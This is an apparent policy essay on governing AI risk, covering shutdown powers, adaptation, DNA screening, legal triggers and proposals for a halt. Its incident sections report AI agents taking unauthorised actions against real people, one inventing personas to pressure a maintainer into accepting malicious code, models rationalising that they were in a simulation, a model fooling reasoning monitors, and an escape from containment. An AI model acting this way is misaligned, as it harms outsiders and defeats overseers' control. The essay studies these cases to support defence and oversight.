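Inspectors also have to learn that something is wrong. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in July 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Once its security team raised the alarm, AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, which it could do because it knew exactly where the agents were running. But the agents had been active since July 25 and nobody noticed until July 28, so being able to shut them down faster wouldn't have helped during those three days.

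Shutting down a testing institute's machines is cheap, but shutting down a commercial data centre is not, because banks, shops and hospitals may depend on the same building. Suppose that a shutdown costs *C*, that it would certainly work, and that an uncontrolled system would otherwise do damage *H*. Officials who suspect such a system with probability *p* should cut the power if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

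*p* > *C*/*H*.

If a shutdown costs $1 billion and the damage would be $100 billion, a 1% probability of that damage is enough to justify the shutdown. If businesses come to rely on AI so heavily that a shutdown costs $20 billion, officials should wait until the probability reaches 20%. The proposal may well cost almost nothing when a government adopts it, but using it costs more as AI spreads through the economy. Backup arrangements, such as hospitals that can work without AI for a week, would make officials more willing to order a shutdown.

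The power to shut down computers is also dangerous. A government could use it against a newspaper, an opposition party or a company that had refused a contract. The usual safeguard is to require approval from a judge or several officials, but a takeoff may not leave enough time for that. A law could allow an immediate shutdown that ended automatically after a day or two unless a court extended it. This would limit abuse but not rule it out, since two days without computers could decide an election. A hostile state or a misaligned AI might also gain control of remote shutdown switches. Sending people to cut the power by hand is slower but harder to hijack.

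Kapoor and Narayanan object to this whole approach in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider it brittle, like other forms of nonproliferation, because one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo it. They also want anyone who proposes restrictions to specify the limits. A register of large data centres is modest by this measure, and would help even a sceptic who only wanted to enforce export controls. A general power to switch off computers is much harder to justify to people who don't expect a takeoff. A legislature could create the register first and debate the shutdown power separately.

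### Defences that leave the model alone

Weight security and compute oversight are both ways to control AI itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers what else a society could change if it took the available AI as given. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three by making the dangerous use less likely, stopping it from succeeding, or limiting the damage.

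One example is a criminal who uses AI to send tailored phishing emails to an arms manufacturer. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that the criminal sends fewer emails. It can train its staff and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, so that fewer emails succeed. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a criminal who gets in steals and sells worthless plans.

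They also discuss terrorists using AI to attack critical infrastructure. We can check whether the measures they suggest would also protect a power grid, for example, from a misaligned model.

| Aim | Measure | Against terrorists who use AI | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make attacks less likely | International agreements to prosecute attackers | Deters some of them | Doesn't deter the model, though it may make its developer more careful |
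| Make attacks less likely | Early detection of intruders | Helps | Helps, if the model can't hide its activity |
| Stop attacks from succeeding | AI that finds and repairs flaws | Helps | Helps, if the defenders' own AI is trustworthy |
| Limit the damage | Backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid | Helps | Helps, if the attack ends |

Punishment is the clearest exception to the idea that these defences work against any attacker, because fear of prison may deter a terrorist but a court can't imprison a model. Measures that make an attack difficult carry over to misalignment much better than measures that penalise the attacker afterwards.

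Bernardi and colleagues also consider a slower kind of misalignment, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Firewalls and backup generators are useless in this case because there is no attack. The remedies are rules about which decisions need a human, audits of what the AI recommends, and an agency with the power to remove a harmful AI system from use, much as competition authorities break up monopolies. These measures would also help in a mild scenario, since an unreliable AI judge is harmful even if it has no aims of its own.

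### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make pathogens, and that a single successful attack might kill thousands or millions of people. But Toner argues that because each capability becomes cheaper over time, restrictions can only delay its spread. Defences take time to build, and Toner calls the head start that defenders get before a dangerous ability is widely available an "adaptation buffer".

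Governments can lengthen the buffer at either end. They can delay the spread of a capability for a while, for example by encouraging companies to keep new models private at first. They can also predict a capability before any model has it. A defender who needs a time *T* for repairs, and whose head start is the lag *L* of open models, is exposed for *T* − *L*. If forecasters give a further warning *F* before the first closed model has the ability, the exposure falls to

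*T* − *L* − *F*,

or to zero if this is negative. For the hospital that needs a year when the lag is three months, six months' warning would cut the exposure from nine months to three. Forecasts have the advantage that they take nothing away from anyone, so people who oppose restrictions can support them.

The buffer helps little unless people use it to prepare. Toner's examples of preparation include educating the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI into widely used security software before attackers have it, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Attackers may not need much money when the buffer ends. On security tasks that both models always solved, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with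 $12.50 for the older closed model Claude Opus 4.5, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from a digital design needs the physical DNA, and may have to order it from a company that makes it. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Because these checks happen when someone tries to turn the design into physical DNA, they work the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a textbook or a misaligned AI that persuaded someone to place the order.

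For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening. They would also pay trusted experts to look for gaps in such controls. Screening is therefore close to a no-regret policy. Its drawbacks are some delay for legitimate researchers and a record of who is working on what, which a repressive government might misuse.

Screening by DNA companies may also last longer than safeguards inside a model, because people who download the model can't remove the companies' checks. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it.

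Screening still has gaps. A customer may find a supplier that doesn't check orders, or may own a machine that makes DNA. Comparing orders with known threats also works poorly against a new design that resembles none of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) suggests training defensive AI on malicious DNA designs so that it can flag suspicious ones. This could narrow this last gap, but developers would have to collect the designs they want to keep from attackers, so they would need strong security.

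### Criminals and models in the same networks

In 2026 both people and AI models broke into real computer systems, so their methods can be compared. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious case, giving the model clearer signs that it was on the real internet barely changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

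AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and developers' filters against hacking were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In October AISI published a follow-up that treated this as an alignment failure. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks by means that their operators did not want, and neither organisation found that a model had pursued a grand aim of its own.

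During the same months, people were using AI to attack British organisations. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen such attacks increase since September, partly because capable open models were cheap. The agency added that attackers were exploiting the same kinds of weakness as before, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently, which leaves less room for error at organisations that neglect basic security.

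*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the models in the tests mostly used basic methods too, such as exposed login details. An organisation that replaces exposed passwords and fixes known flaws shuts out both kinds of intruder, without deciding whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger. Ordinary precautions also limited the damage in AISI's tests. General network monitoring detected the agents, a human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a sealed environment.

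This is the best evidence that one set of defences can serve several scenarios, but it comes from a few cases in unusual conditions. AISI warns that in several of them the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which may not stop a more capable agent. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This supports containment as well as public defences, because the models reached companies and people who had no part in the tests.

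### Can defenders keep up?

AI helps defenders find flaws as well. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes NCSC head Richard Horne on software makers that now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand in a month. But someone still has to install each repair, and attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version. More repairs may therefore put hospitals that update slowly in greater danger.

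The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital has to make sure that an automated repair won't switch off a ventilator, while an attacker doesn't have to care what breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this point, since attackers can skip the slow organisational changes that they expect to delay AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Public defences are more urgent because those changes still slow defenders down. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies that can't defend themselves.

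A defensive AI that watches a whole network and can shut parts of it down is useful against criminals but dangerous if it is misaligned. It may also be easy to fool. When Anthropic tested whether new monitors would have caught its past incidents, the ones that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Defenders can reduce these risks by limiting what the AI may change and by combining it with simple rules that no argument can alter, such as a block on certain connections.

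### Against a far more capable system

Security experts usually combine several barriers so that an attacker who gets past one will meet another. If three barriers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But if a much more capable attacker gets past each barrier 90% of the time, about 73% of its attempts succeed. The barriers may also fail together, for example if the attacker can deceive every person who operates them.

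Some of the conditions that make the defences work are already weakening. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC described a "step change" in AI's ability to attack. Two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. But patches protect only against flaws that somebody has found, so a system that finds new flaws faster than people can fix them would always have a way in. A system could also design a pathogen that is on no screening list if it understood biology much better than its opponents.

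Toner explicitly leaves this danger out of the argument for adaptation. People have long experience of new technologies that put powerful tools into the wrong hands, but no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Toner is also pessimistic about misuse if several new threats arrive within a few years, since each threat needs its own buffer and the same officials would have to deal with all of them.

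Physical barriers are likely to hold longest, because a more intelligent system can't send two terabytes any faster through a narrow connection. A company automating its own research might be willing to keep such a system in an enclave, since most of the system's value would come from work done there. But the company would still want to use the results, and the people checking them would have to understand research by a system better at research than they were.

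## Can policy wait for evidence and then adapt?

Licences, shutdown powers and the strictest security are wasteful if the danger they address never appears, so a government might prefer to wait until it knows more before imposing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change fast but evidence about their risks and possible safeguards emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

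Governments have regulated too early in some cases and too late in others. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", as an example of how demands for evidence can delay regulation.

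More testing doesn't always resolve the dilemma. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release, warns that models can change their behaviour between testing and real use.

Some developers have acted without waiting for proof. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of the same name, notes that in 2025 major companies could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with stronger safeguards. But only 3% of the 375 specialised biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

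### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before acting can keep that evidence from being produced. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report, so outside researchers could not learn which design choices had caused it. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's email about a defect can help plaintiffs win a lawsuit. If nobody has to document harm, a lack of documented harm is weak evidence of safety.

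Some dangers also leave no record until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times, then exploded after its tenth launch in 1986. Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes were one reason engineers neglected warnings.

Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to pass a reporting rule sooner.

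Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. For example, developers would register frontier models and document their computing power and shutdown procedures, and courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15. Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute, although California has since passed SB 53.

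Casper and colleagues criticise Narayanan and 16 co-authors, but the two groups disagree less than the title of the critique suggests. Narayanan's group had asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and also called for incident reports and a registry. Both groups could therefore support a reporting law and still disagree about licences. The burden of process rules is more open to dispute. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a few extra models practically negligible, but disclosures can also help rivals. Their proposal would give the public only a redacted version of the documents.

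### Rules with conditions attached

Evidence alone doesn't settle what to do, so officials who haven't agreed on a response beforehand may spend a crisis arguing about it. An if-then commitment specifies an observable condition, called the trigger, and the response that will follow. Suppose legislators worry that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals. They could pass a law that releases money for emergency repairs at hospitals once the best open-weight model reaches a certain score on a hacking test. The law would appoint an institute to run the test every month, set the money aside in advance, and specify when the payments would end. Legislators could vote for it whether they expect models to reach that score next spring or never.

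AI companies already make commitments of this kind. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a dangerous capability rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A capability rated "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one feature these policies share.

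A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. A legal trigger puts the condition in a statute, so the company can't change it, but legislators may be slow to correct it. For example, the $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would soon have been outdated. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to an agency that can update them quickly, though they accept that an agency is less accountable than a legislature.

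Legislators can also give a law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. This suits a restriction that rests on a disputed forecast. For example, if legislators passed a licensing law because they expected a takeoff by 2029, it could expire in 2030. However, a deadlocked legislature might let a useful law lapse, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Protections that help in every scenario, such as those for whistleblowers, are therefore safer without an expiry date.

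Deregulation can be equally hard to undo. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock argue that, had the ban passed, Congress probably would not have reversed it or replaced the state laws with federal ones. The ban's expiry after ten years would have made little difference to anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

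### Building powers before using them

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate competently later. They would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, expand their testing institutes, and recruit a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies. These preparations take years, so a government that starts only once the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

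The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend on it. They think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years. They would therefore accept a 95% chance of wasting the money spent on a given measure. This resembles the reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake outweighs a small probability. But the objection has less force here because the government would be risking tax revenue instead of citizens' freedom to build and use AI. If progress stalls, most of the preparations will be redundant, a small loss that Hanson's standard allows but a strict no-regret test does not.

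Preparation can take little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so even an undemanding measure can be lost when the administration changes.

A government might also misuse the powers it builds. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list for this reason, citing a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Without such powers, however, officials might have excellent information about a takeoff but no authority to stop it. A legal trigger is a possible compromise, because the power to order a halt would exist only while a specified condition held. Someone independent of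 the government would have to decide whether the condition was met.

### What is it worth to decide later?

Option value is what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger has a 30% chance of being real. If it is, a licensing law does 2 points of good in its first year and 8 afterwards. If it isn't, the law does 1 point of harm in its first year and 4 afterwards. A year of study will reveal whether the danger is real.

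A permanent law passed today has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 points, so a government that had to commit now would do nothing and get 0. If it waits a year and legislates only if the danger is real, it expects 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points. If it passes a one-year law now and renews it only if the danger is real, it expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 points. Flexibility is therefore worth up to 2.4 points, and a government can get nearly all of this by acting early if the law is easy to end.

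| Choice today | Evidence arrives within the year | Evidence arrives too late | Without a law, developers publish the model's weights | The law proves impossible to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| One-year law | 2.3 | −0.1 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Wait a year | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Never legislate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting a year gains the government nothing if the evidence hasn't arrived by then. Waiting also gains nothing if developers publish the weights in the meantime, because a law can no longer help, but a temporary law passed at the start still works. If companies or officials come to depend on that law and nobody can repeal it, waiting is better. If both the publication and the law are irreversible, there is no option value left and the government can do no better than zero.

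### How fast would a government have to be?

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, a time horizon *H* would grow in *t* months to

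*H* × 2^(*t*/3.6),

which is about ten times as long after a year and a hundred times after two.

Legislation is slow by comparison. Fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. At the current pace, time horizons would increase 18-fold over a period that long. The EU passed its AI Act in March 2024, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to BISI. A delay of that length would now allow an increase of more than 250-fold. These are projections for future delays, since progress was slower in 2024, and the trend may not last. A longer time horizon also doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous.

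A trigger has to allow for the time a response takes. If a danger begins at a time horizon *H*, the response takes *T* months, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the trigger should be no higher than *H*/2^(*T*/3.6). For a danger that begins at 1,000 hours, a government that needs a year to respond has to start at about 100 hours, while one that needs three months can wait until about 560. Preparation therefore gives the second government nine more months to gather evidence. If AI improves more slowly, both can wait longer.

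Measurement errors use up some of this time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people were consistently off by as much as people differ from each other, the true horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter. At the current pace, an error of that size could make a trigger fire more than four months too early or too late.

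The uncertainty was greater early in 2026, when METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the best models. In January the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says that the forecast already seemed much too low. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is about 13 months of progress at the current pace. If a law had set a trigger at 24 hours, officials could not have told whether the model had reached it. METR has since added longer tasks, and it will have to keep adding them for such a trigger to remain usable.

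### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer can respond much faster than a legislature. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had published the rule for "Critical" models more than a year earlier, and acted before it was certain that Astra had reached that level.

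The pause in September came after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filters on September 20 and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI later dated the pause from September 20 to October 1. However, Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided on the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. With these conflicting accounts, outsiders could not easily tell what had set off the pause, or when.

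They also had no way to check when the pause should end. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the judgement to the company. No law required either pause, and Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Rival companies could continue, and the pauses did not stop criminals from misusing models that were already public.

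Still, OpenAI did more than restart. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training without live internet access and a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Supporters of triggers hope for this kind of adaptation, but the evidence for it came from breaches. Condon reports that the agents on the federal websites apparently exposed no confidential information, but a company that learns from breaches depends on its first serious incident being survivable.

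During the September pause, OpenAI also proposed a safer default. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.) Training would stop unless there was evidence of safety, whereas an ordinary trigger lets it continue until there is evidence of danger. A late signal would therefore cause delay instead of harm. However, developers would lose time even if their models were harmless, and a misaligned model might still produce reassuring evidence.

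### Telling others what you will do

OpenAI's pauses covered only its own systems. A serious incident could also require a cloud provider to disconnect customers, a hospital to switch to manual procedures and a government to warn its allies. Mengesha argues that company safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect this coordination. The policies set triggers for internal measures and treat each type of hazard separately. They don't cover, for example, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety controls, or a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself.

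Mengesha's registry is meant to fill this gap. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and each company, infrastructure operator and agency would file the threshold at which it would act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the filings. It might find that three hospitals were relying on the same backup supplier, or that a cloud provider planned to wait for a government order that no agency planned to give. The public could read the scenarios, but sensitive responses might go only to the authority and the organisations involved. Participants could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

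Part of the argument rests on an experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg about climate tipping points. In such games, players contribute to a common fund, and everyone suffers a large loss if the total falls short of a threshold. Mengesha reports that cooperation collapses when players don't know where the threshold is, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

An invented example shows why this can happen. Ten players must contribute 100 coins in total to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50. If everyone else gives 10, a player who holds back one coin saves that coin but loses 50, so everyone has a reason to pay. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, one more coin lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 200. That is worth 2.5 coins to the group but only 0.25 to the player who pays, so each player keeps the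 coin. Mengesha also includes uncertainty about the consequences of a disaster, but this should matter less, because players who know the threshold still know how much they have to contribute.

AI companies are in a similar position if slowing down is expensive and nobody knows which capability would be catastrophic. With a registry, each company would know how the others planned to respond but not where the threshold lies, so it might still see little reason to stop first. Bonds could help more than publicity because they make breaking a promise expensive.

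Mengesha acknowledges that participants might file plans they can't or won't carry out, that the scenarios might be too narrow, and that the filings could create false confidence. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems. A first version would need only these exercises, willing participants, a set of scenarios and someone to review the plans, so a government could try it without waiting for an international agreement.

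### Choosing what to watch

A trigger lets people with different forecasts support the same rule, because they don't have to agree on how likely the condition is to be met. They still need to agree on what to measure, and each indicator suits some scenarios better than others.

| Indicator | Rises early if | Could stay low while | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on software tasks | AI is about to automate AI research | Criminals misuse older, cheaper models | Independent evaluators such as METR |
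| Pace of research inside a company | A takeoff has begun | Misuse spreads through public models | The company, and evaluators it admits |
| Hacking ability of open-weight models | Widespread misuse is close | A closed model escapes control | Anyone who can run the models |
| Reported attacks on hospitals and utilities | Misuse is already under way | A misaligned system hides its activity | Governments, if victims report attacks |
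| Share of working hours in which people use AI | AI is changing the economy | Progress stays inside a few laboratories | Statistical offices |

A single set of tests can support opposite conclusions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same update that found rapid progress on software, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A policy trigger based on coding might have been met that month, while one based on open-ended research would not have been. People who disagree about scenarios will therefore also disagree about which indicator to use. Someone who expects a takeoff will want the coding trigger, while someone who expects human judgement to remain a bottleneck will prefer the research one.

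This is still progress, because the two sides can now argue about something measurable. But the most direct sign of a takeoff is hard to interpret, even with inside access. When METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. A trigger based on that estimate would need a rule for what happens when the evaluators can't agree.

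Using several indicators makes the policy less dependent on one scenario but produces more false alarms. If five independent indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Requiring all five before acting would make false alarms very rare, but timely responses would be rare too. A government could instead match the response to the strength of the evidence. Any one indicator could trigger an audit or extra help for hospitals, which cost little if the alarm is false. A halt to training could require two, such as a long time horizon and faster research inside a company, since in a takeoff the other three might not change until much later.

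## What does a policy that fits every scenario leave undone?

A trigger for halting AI training is useless if nobody can carry out the halt. Most of the measures that people with opposing expectations about AI agree on wouldn't make a halt possible. A country could have excellent audits, incident reports, DNA screening and hospital security while its developers remained free to build ever more capable systems. People who expect superintelligence soon think such a programme misses the main danger. Other critics worry more about what governments would do to stop those developers. Governments also often fail to pay for the measures that everyone supports.

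### If superintelligence is near

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for a worldwide halt. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that moved from technical alignment research towards policy in 2023. They expect AI to far surpass human experts in every field, possibly this decade. They think developers can neither inspect a system's goals nor reliably shape them, and that learning how may take decades. If they are right, building superintelligence before then would probably end in human extinction.

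Many people support measures against urgent threats, such as the ability to shut down a rogue system quickly. Barnett and Scher want these too, but consider them insufficient because they don't give researchers time to learn how to build a safe system. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of frontier models has a 5% chance of escaping human control for good. The chance of this happening within 20 generations is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If these measures halve the risk from each generation, the total risk falls to about 40%, a large improvement but still a terrible prospect. But if the risk is only one in 10,000 per generation, the same measures lower the total from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the case for giving up decades of new AI is much weaker.

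Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate each on four dangers, including "lock-in", a lasting bad outcome such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Response | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
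| US National Project | Washington races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Leave development to private companies, with few controls | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold AI back by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The common measures would mostly improve the Light-Touch world, which Barnett and Scher consider extremely unsafe. They are also pessimistic about relying on better defences there, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

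By these ratings, a halt is at least as good as every alternative on all four dangers. But the ratings are the judgement of two people who already favoured a halt, and they apply only to a halt that works. If two countries stopped and a third carried on in secret, the risks could be quite different. Barnett and Scher acknowledge other drawbacks. A halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI, and it isn't a complete strategy, since somebody would eventually have to decide how to resume.

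They don't think there is enough political will for a halt today, so for now they ask governments to preserve the option. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should support building it, because the ability to monitor AI projects and enforce limits would also help against terrorism, and governments could build the Off Switch without committing to use it.

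This argument is more persuasive for monitoring than for enforcement. Barnett and Scher concede that governments might abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, though they believe careful design and shared control among countries would reduce the risk. Someone who mainly fears authoritarian government could reasonably prefer that nobody had that power. Whether the Off Switch is a good policy therefore depends on the scenario, although it has smaller downsides than an immediate halt.

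Researchers have already drafted treaties for a halt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People would keep the AI applications they have now. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the draft concerns verification.

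Some AI leaders might welcome such an agreement. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Bernie Sanders' Senate office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February. Both may be sincere and still keep developing AI, because neither can stop the other. An agreement with inspections could solve that problem, but President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

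### A ban by one country

The Sanders–Casar bill would begin in the United States by banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit their plans to a federal department before building an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

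In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from September 3, the sponsors say their bill holds AI companies to their promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if they could not make a system safe, and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes endorsements of the bill from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

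The bill's wording may reach further than its sponsors intend. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait, defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. When they introduced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can already do both, so by their own account it would outlaw models that people already use. Yet Casar told reporters that it wouldn't pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

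In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. Such a bill might attract Republican votes, and it would directly target a takeoff while leaving most commercial AI alone. However, someone would have to decide how much a model may help AI researchers before it counts as improving itself. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the broader bill. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

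A ban in one country also does little if other countries continue. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. Casar says some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and asked for a "more measured approach".

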